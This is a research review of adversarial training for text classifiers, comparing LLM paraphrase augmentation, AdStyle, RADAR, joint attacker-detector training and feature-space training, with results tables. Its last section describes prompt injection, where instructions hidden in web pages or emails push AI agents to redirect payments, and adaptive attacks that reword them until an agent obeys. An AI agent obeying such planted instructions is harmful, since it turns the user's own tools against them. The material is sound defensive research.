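Training on LLM paraphrases did little to stop attackers who edit a text word by word. It should help more when the attacker also uses an LLM, because the training examples then resemble the attack. For instance, someone spreading an invented story can have a chatbot rewrite it in the style of a respected newspaper, and a developer can train a fake-news detector on similar rewrites.

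Studies of this setting report large gains. In some of them, though, the test attacks came from the same LLM as the training examples, which can make a classifier look more robust than it is.

### Why a shared generator can overstate robustness

Each LLM tends to produce certain phrases and sentence lengths. A classifier trained on one LLM's rewrites can learn to recognise these patterns without getting better at judging rewritten text in general. It will then do well against attackers who use that LLM but may still fail against attackers who use another.

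Suppose that a classifier labels half of all LLM rewrites correctly. Training on one LLM's rewrites teaches it to recognise a habit, so it now labels every text with that habit correctly but does no better on the rest. If a share $h$ of the test rewrites have the habit, its accuracy is

$$h + 0.5(1-h)$$

In an invented example, 60% of the first LLM's rewrites have the habit, and the developer measures an accuracy of 80%. Only 10% of another LLM's rewrites have it, and accuracy against that LLM is 55%. If accuracy was 50% in both tests before training, the same training appears to add 30 points in the first test and 5 in the second.

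If an LLM rewrites both the real and the fake articles used for training, the classifier can't use the LLM's style to tell them apart, but it may still learn to handle only that LLM's style. Reusing the training prompts in the test can cause a similar problem, even with a different LLM.

### AdStyle: searching for prompts that confuse a detector

SheepDog, an earlier defence for fake-news detectors, trains on LLM rewrites in four fixed tones: objective and professional, neutral, emotionally triggering, and sensational. Park, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Style Augmentation via Large Language Model for Robust Fake News Detection*, argue that a detector may memorise fixed styles, and that styles chosen by hand may miss its weaknesses. Their method, AdStyle, searches for new prompts as the detector trains. It runs for ten rounds, with GPT-3.5-Turbo as the LLM:

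1. The LLM receives earlier rewriting prompts with their scores, and proposes 30 new prompts that should confuse the detector more.
2. The LLM applies each prompt to 30 training articles, and the program measures how well the detector still separates real from fake.
3. The program picks three prompts that confuse the detector, preserve meaning and differ from one another.
4. The LLM rewrites the whole training set with each of the three. The detector trains for one epoch on the originals and the rewrites, which keep their original labels.

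The score of a prompt $c$ is

$$s_c = |0.5 - \text{AUC}_c|$$

Here $\text{AUC}_c$ is the detector's AUC on articles rewritten with that prompt. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so a score of zero means the detector can't distinguish real articles from fake ones. The search avoids prompts that bring the AUC near zero, where the detector would be wrong almost every time, because Park and colleagues think those prompts disrupt the content.

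In step 3, the program encodes the articles before and after rewriting and averages the change for each prompt to get a vector. It lengthens the vector if the prompt brings the AUC close to 0.5, or if the LLM judges that the rewrites kept the articles' meaning. It then picks three vectors that lie far apart.

AdStyle selects prompts rather than individual texts, and every rewrite goes into training whether or not it fools the detector. This should let fewer wrong labels build up than keeping only the rewrites that appear to fool the detector. A prompt that changes the meaning of many articles could still score well, and the only check against this is the LLM's own judgement of whether the meaning is preserved.

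The search soon produced strange prompts, including one for "a nonsensical and absurdly exaggerated tone with a hint of horror". Another, for a chaotic tone, turned a report about Senator John McCain into one about McCain meeting "his campaign peeps and rich donors, you know?"

The comparison included SheepDog and three other defences. UDA trains the detector to give similar answers to a text and its back-translation, and RADAR trains a paraphraser to fool the detector. ENDEF is meant to stop the detector from relying on names. For the test attacks, GPT-3.5-Turbo rewrote articles in the styles of CNN, *The New York Times*, *The Sun* and the *National Enquirer*. The table gives the average AUC under these attacks.

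| Training | PolitiFact (politics) | GossipCop (celebrities) | Constraint (COVID-19 posts) | PolitiFact, a tenth of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.855 | 0.845 | 0.874 | 0.611 |
| UDA | 0.856 | 0.859 | 0.930 | 0.624 |
| ENDEF | 0.813 | 0.862 | 0.884 | 0.638 |
| RADAR | 0.857 | 0.862 | 0.909 | 0.722 |
| SheepDog | 0.901 | 0.867 | 0.963 | 0.653 |
| AdStyle | 0.940 | 0.872 | 0.972 | 0.783 |

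AdStyle did best throughout, but its lead over SheepDog was large only on PolitiFact. On unaltered PolitiFact articles, it raised the AUC from 0.936 to 0.946, so the extra robustness didn't reduce ordinary performance there. On unaltered Constraint posts, UDA did best with the full training set, though ordinary training had already reached an AUC of 0.989.

Feedback from the detector seems to matter most. When Park and colleagues removed the scores from step 1, the AUC on attacked PolitiFact articles fell from 0.940 to 0.883, below SheepDog's. When they picked prompts at random in step 3, it fell only to 0.930. The PolitiFact test set has about 155 articles, so a difference of 0.01 means little.

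These tests used the same LLM for training and attack, but with different prompts. Park and colleagues also tested attacks written by Gemini-Pro. AdStyle's AUC was 0.912, against 0.831 for ordinary training. This gain of 0.081 was almost as large as its 0.085 gain against GPT-3.5-Turbo, but its lead over SheepDog shrank from 0.039 to 0.022. AdStyle also kept its lead when the attacker asked for a summary, supplied a real CNN article as an example, or used a trained paraphraser. AdStyle's gain over ordinary training therefore depends little on using the same generator as the attacker, though part of its lead over SheepDog may depend on it.

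None of these attackers searched for prompts that fool the finished detector. One attacker prompted the LLM to evade detection, but based the advice in the prompt on the LLM's own guess about the article rather than on the detector's output. Running AdStyle's search again after training would be a harder test.

AdStyle's rewrites were less natural than SheepDog's as measured by average perplexity (9.05 against 4.26), but they made better training data. Their lower predictability may not be why, because AdStyle also used about 30 prompts over its ten rounds, compared with SheepDog's four, and chose them with the detector's help.

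Prompting an LLM to judge the articles, without retraining it, did worse. GPT-4 reached an AUC of only 0.782 on unaltered PolitiFact articles, and *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026) found that prompted LLMs scored below chance on the most damaging style rewrites.

In *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks*, Tahmasebi, Müller-Budack and Ewerth (2026) found that detectors tend to accept neutral articles as real and reject emotional ones as fake, so an LLM can fool them by changing an article's tone. Their defence uses an LLM to rewrite every article neutrally, both before training and before classification. With this defence, the developer wants the same LLM at both stages, because its rewrite replaces whatever tone the attacker chose. This requires an LLM call for every article the detector checks.

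### Giving the attacker a written critique

AdStyle's search receives one number as feedback on each prompt, whereas *RADAR* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the attacking LLM written advice. This is a different method from the paraphraser of the same name. The LLM turns real news into fake news by changing facts. RADAR then finds the five words that most influenced the detector and uses a second prompt to turn them into reasons why the article looked suspicious and suggestions for the next attempt. RADAR also shows the LLM an earlier successful attempt and briefly trains it on one. After each of five rounds, the detector trains on 500 new fakes and 500 real articles.

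For comparison, the researchers trained one detector in rounds on fakes from an LLM that received no feedback, and another in a single stage on the same total number of fakes. The table gives the AUC averaged over three small attacking LLMs. All the detectors had access to related news articles.

| Training | Published test set | Fakes by GPT-5.3 Instant |
|---|---|---|
| All fakes at once | 0.677 | 0.632 |
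| Five rounds, no feedback | 0.699 | 0.645 |
| Five rounds with feedback | 0.750 | 0.694 |

GPT-5.3 Instant was not used in training, and every detector did worse against its articles. But the advantage of feedback over rounds without feedback fell only from 0.051 to 0.049. This is good evidence that the benefit isn't confined to one generator, although each result comes from a single training run and GPT-5.3 Instant didn't adapt its articles to each detector.

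Unlike AdStyle's examples, these may not keep the original label. In one, an explosion of unknown cause became an explosion caused by a faulty gas line, which changed the correct label from real to fake. The study therefore supports feedback loops in general more than it supports rewrites that keep their label.

### Training an attacker and a detector together

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Iron Sharpens Iron*, train a classifier to tell machine-written text from human writing. An attacker wants to make machine-written text pass as human with as few changes as possible. Their training attacker swaps individual tokens (words or parts of words) and doesn't rewrite sentences:

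1. A separate language model reads the text, and a small scoring network estimates which tokens matter most to the detector.
2. The program shifts the vectors of those tokens in the direction that most changes the separate model's answer, then finds real tokens that match the shifted vectors and have the same part of speech.
3. It swaps tokens in order of importance until the detector calls the text human or no important tokens remain.
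4. It restores the original tokens one at a time and keeps each restoration if the detector is still wrong.

At every training step, the program first updates the scoring network to make the attack more effective, then trains the detector on the original and altered texts with equal weight. The detector therefore trains on weak attacks early and stronger ones as it improves.

Li and colleagues compared this joint training with two simpler defences, each of which adds altered texts to the training set once. One adds texts with character and formatting edits, and the other adds paraphrases from Dipper, a model that reorders, merges and splits sentences. The table shows attack success rates.

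| Test attack | Ordinary training | Edited texts added once | Paraphrases added once | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character and formatting edits | 34.7% | 4.6% | 32.3% | 8.9% |
| Dipper paraphrases | 70.6% | 54.7% | 6.3% | 3.5% |
| Typos added, then corrected, during writing | 60.1% | 61.6% | 59.7% | 1.1% |
| TextFooler | 72.3% | 70.8% | 70.0% | 6.1% |
| The joint training attacker | 96.6% | 87.1% | 84.3% | 46.1% |

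Testing a defence with the same generator that wrote its training examples can be misleading. Adding paraphrases to the training data once seemed to almost solve the problem when tested only on Dipper's paraphrases, but it barely helped against edits, typos and TextFooler. Adding edited texts once had the same weakness, so the weakness isn't specific to natural examples.

In this study, joint training protected a classifier against Dipper's natural paraphrases without using those paraphrases or any other natural training examples.

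Training an attacker and detector against each other doesn't by itself guarantee such broad protection. The older RADAR method also does this, using an attacker that paraphrases. Paraphrases fooled the resulting detector only 2.1% of the time, but the typo attack fooled it 41.5% of the time.

Li and colleagues also trained a detector on a fixed set of adversarial texts while leaving everything else the same. After six epochs, paraphrases still fooled it 34.1% of the time, compared with 3.5% under joint training. Joint training provides both fresh examples and an improving attacker, so this test doesn't separate their effects. In a second experiment, joint training still cut the paraphrase success rate to 10.8% with the fewest calls to the detector that the researchers tried, which suggests that fresh examples matter a great deal.

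The study's main result is an average success rate of 5.5% across all attacks, but this average includes two attacks that almost never fooled the ordinary detector. The attacker used in training still succeeded 46.1% of the time. Joint training cut the success rate of paraphrases against one large detector from 82.0% to 1.7%, but paraphrases still succeeded 35.6% and 43.4% of the time against the two smallest detectors.

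Another reason for caution is that the success rates count only machine-written texts that pass as human, so a detector that labeled nearly everything machine-written would also score well. Average accuracy on German and Urdu texts rose from 62% to 70%, which is somewhat reassuring, but these were secondary tests and not in the study's main language.

### Malicious instructions: paraphrases or shifted numbers?

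*Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik, 2026) compares LLM paraphrases with adversarial examples that aren't text. The paper's detector protects AI agents, programs that use an LLM to carry out tasks such as making payments. An attacker may try to make an agent send money elsewhere by hiding an instruction in a web page or email that it reads. The detector checks each sentence and removes those it classifies as malicious.

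A fixed encoder represents each sentence with two sets of numbers. One encodes the sentence alone, and the other measures how much the encoding of the user's request and the whole document changes when the sentence is present. A small network classifies the sentence from these numbers. The researchers trained it further in two ways:

- **Feature-space training** shifts the numbers for malicious sentences directly, within a fixed limit, in the direction that increases the network's error. The program recalculates the shifts as the network learns. The results need not correspond to any possible sentence.
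- **Paraphrase training** uses rewrites by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which rewrote each malicious instruction three times in each of seven styles. It made them once, without seeing the detector's answers.

Both methods use the loss

$$L = \alpha L_{\text{adv}} + (1-\alpha)L_{\text{orig}}$$

where $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the loss on the adversarial examples, $L_{\text{orig}}$ is the loss on the original ones, and $\alpha$ sets the balance.

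The test attacks came from a different LLM, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which rewrote each instruction over six rounds and was told after each attempt whether the protected agent had obeyed. These adaptive attacks are a much harder test than a fixed collection of attacks. PIGuard, an existing detector, blocked every fixed attack on the AgentDojo benchmark, but 26.7% of the adaptive attacks succeeded against it.

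The next table gives the share of ordinary tasks that the agent, GPT-4o-mini, completed when not under attack, followed by the success rate of adaptive attacks. AgentDyn is a benchmark with longer tasks and tools that weren't in the training data.

| Training | $\alpha$ | AgentDojo: tasks, attacks | AgentDyn: tasks, attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 0 | 57.6%, 8.0% | 36.7%, 8.6% |
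| Feature-space | 0.01 | 49.4%, 4.2% | 24.7%, 6.9% |
| Paraphrases | 0.01 | 50.5%, 3.8% | 26.1%, 6.5% |
| Feature-space | 0.05 | 44.0%, 2.1% | 7.0%, 2.9% |
| Paraphrases | 0.05 | 41.7%, 0% | 3.3%, 1.6% |
| Feature-space | 0.1 | 44.0%, 1.9% | 6.7%, 2.4% |
| Paraphrases | 0.1 | 24.6%, 0% | 0%, 1.2% |

At an $\alpha$ of 0.01, training on paraphrases did slightly better on every measure, but the differences were about as large as the variation between training runs. At higher values of $\alpha$, it stopped more attacks but interfered more with the agent's ordinary work. At 0.1, an agent protected by a detector trained on paraphrases completed no AgentDyn tasks. The fixed attacks on AgentDojo don't show which method is better, because the detector blocked all of them even without adversarial training.

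Liu and colleagues emphasise that both methods reduce attacks with a moderate loss of ordinary task completion. That description fits AgentDojo better than AgentDyn, where either method at 0.01 lowered attack success by about two percentage points and ordinary task completion by more than ten. Averages also hide large differences between kinds of task. With paraphrases at 0.01, attack success on workplace messaging tasks fell from 14.3% to 6.3% with no loss of task completion, while completion of travel tasks fell from 50% to 30%.

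The test attacker was a different LLM from the one that wrote the training examples, and it adapted to the defence, so a shared generator can't explain the gains. The researchers didn't run the same test with DeepSeek as the attacker, so we can't tell how much larger the gains would have looked.

The near tie may have occurred because the paraphrases, as in Tamber and colleagues' study, weren't selected for causing errors, while the shifted numbers were chosen to exploit the network's current weaknesses. This difference could have offset any advantage natural examples have against natural attacks. Some paraphrases may also have lost the malicious instruction. Training on those would teach the detector to delete harmless sentences, which may partly explain why heavy paraphrase training made the agent useless.
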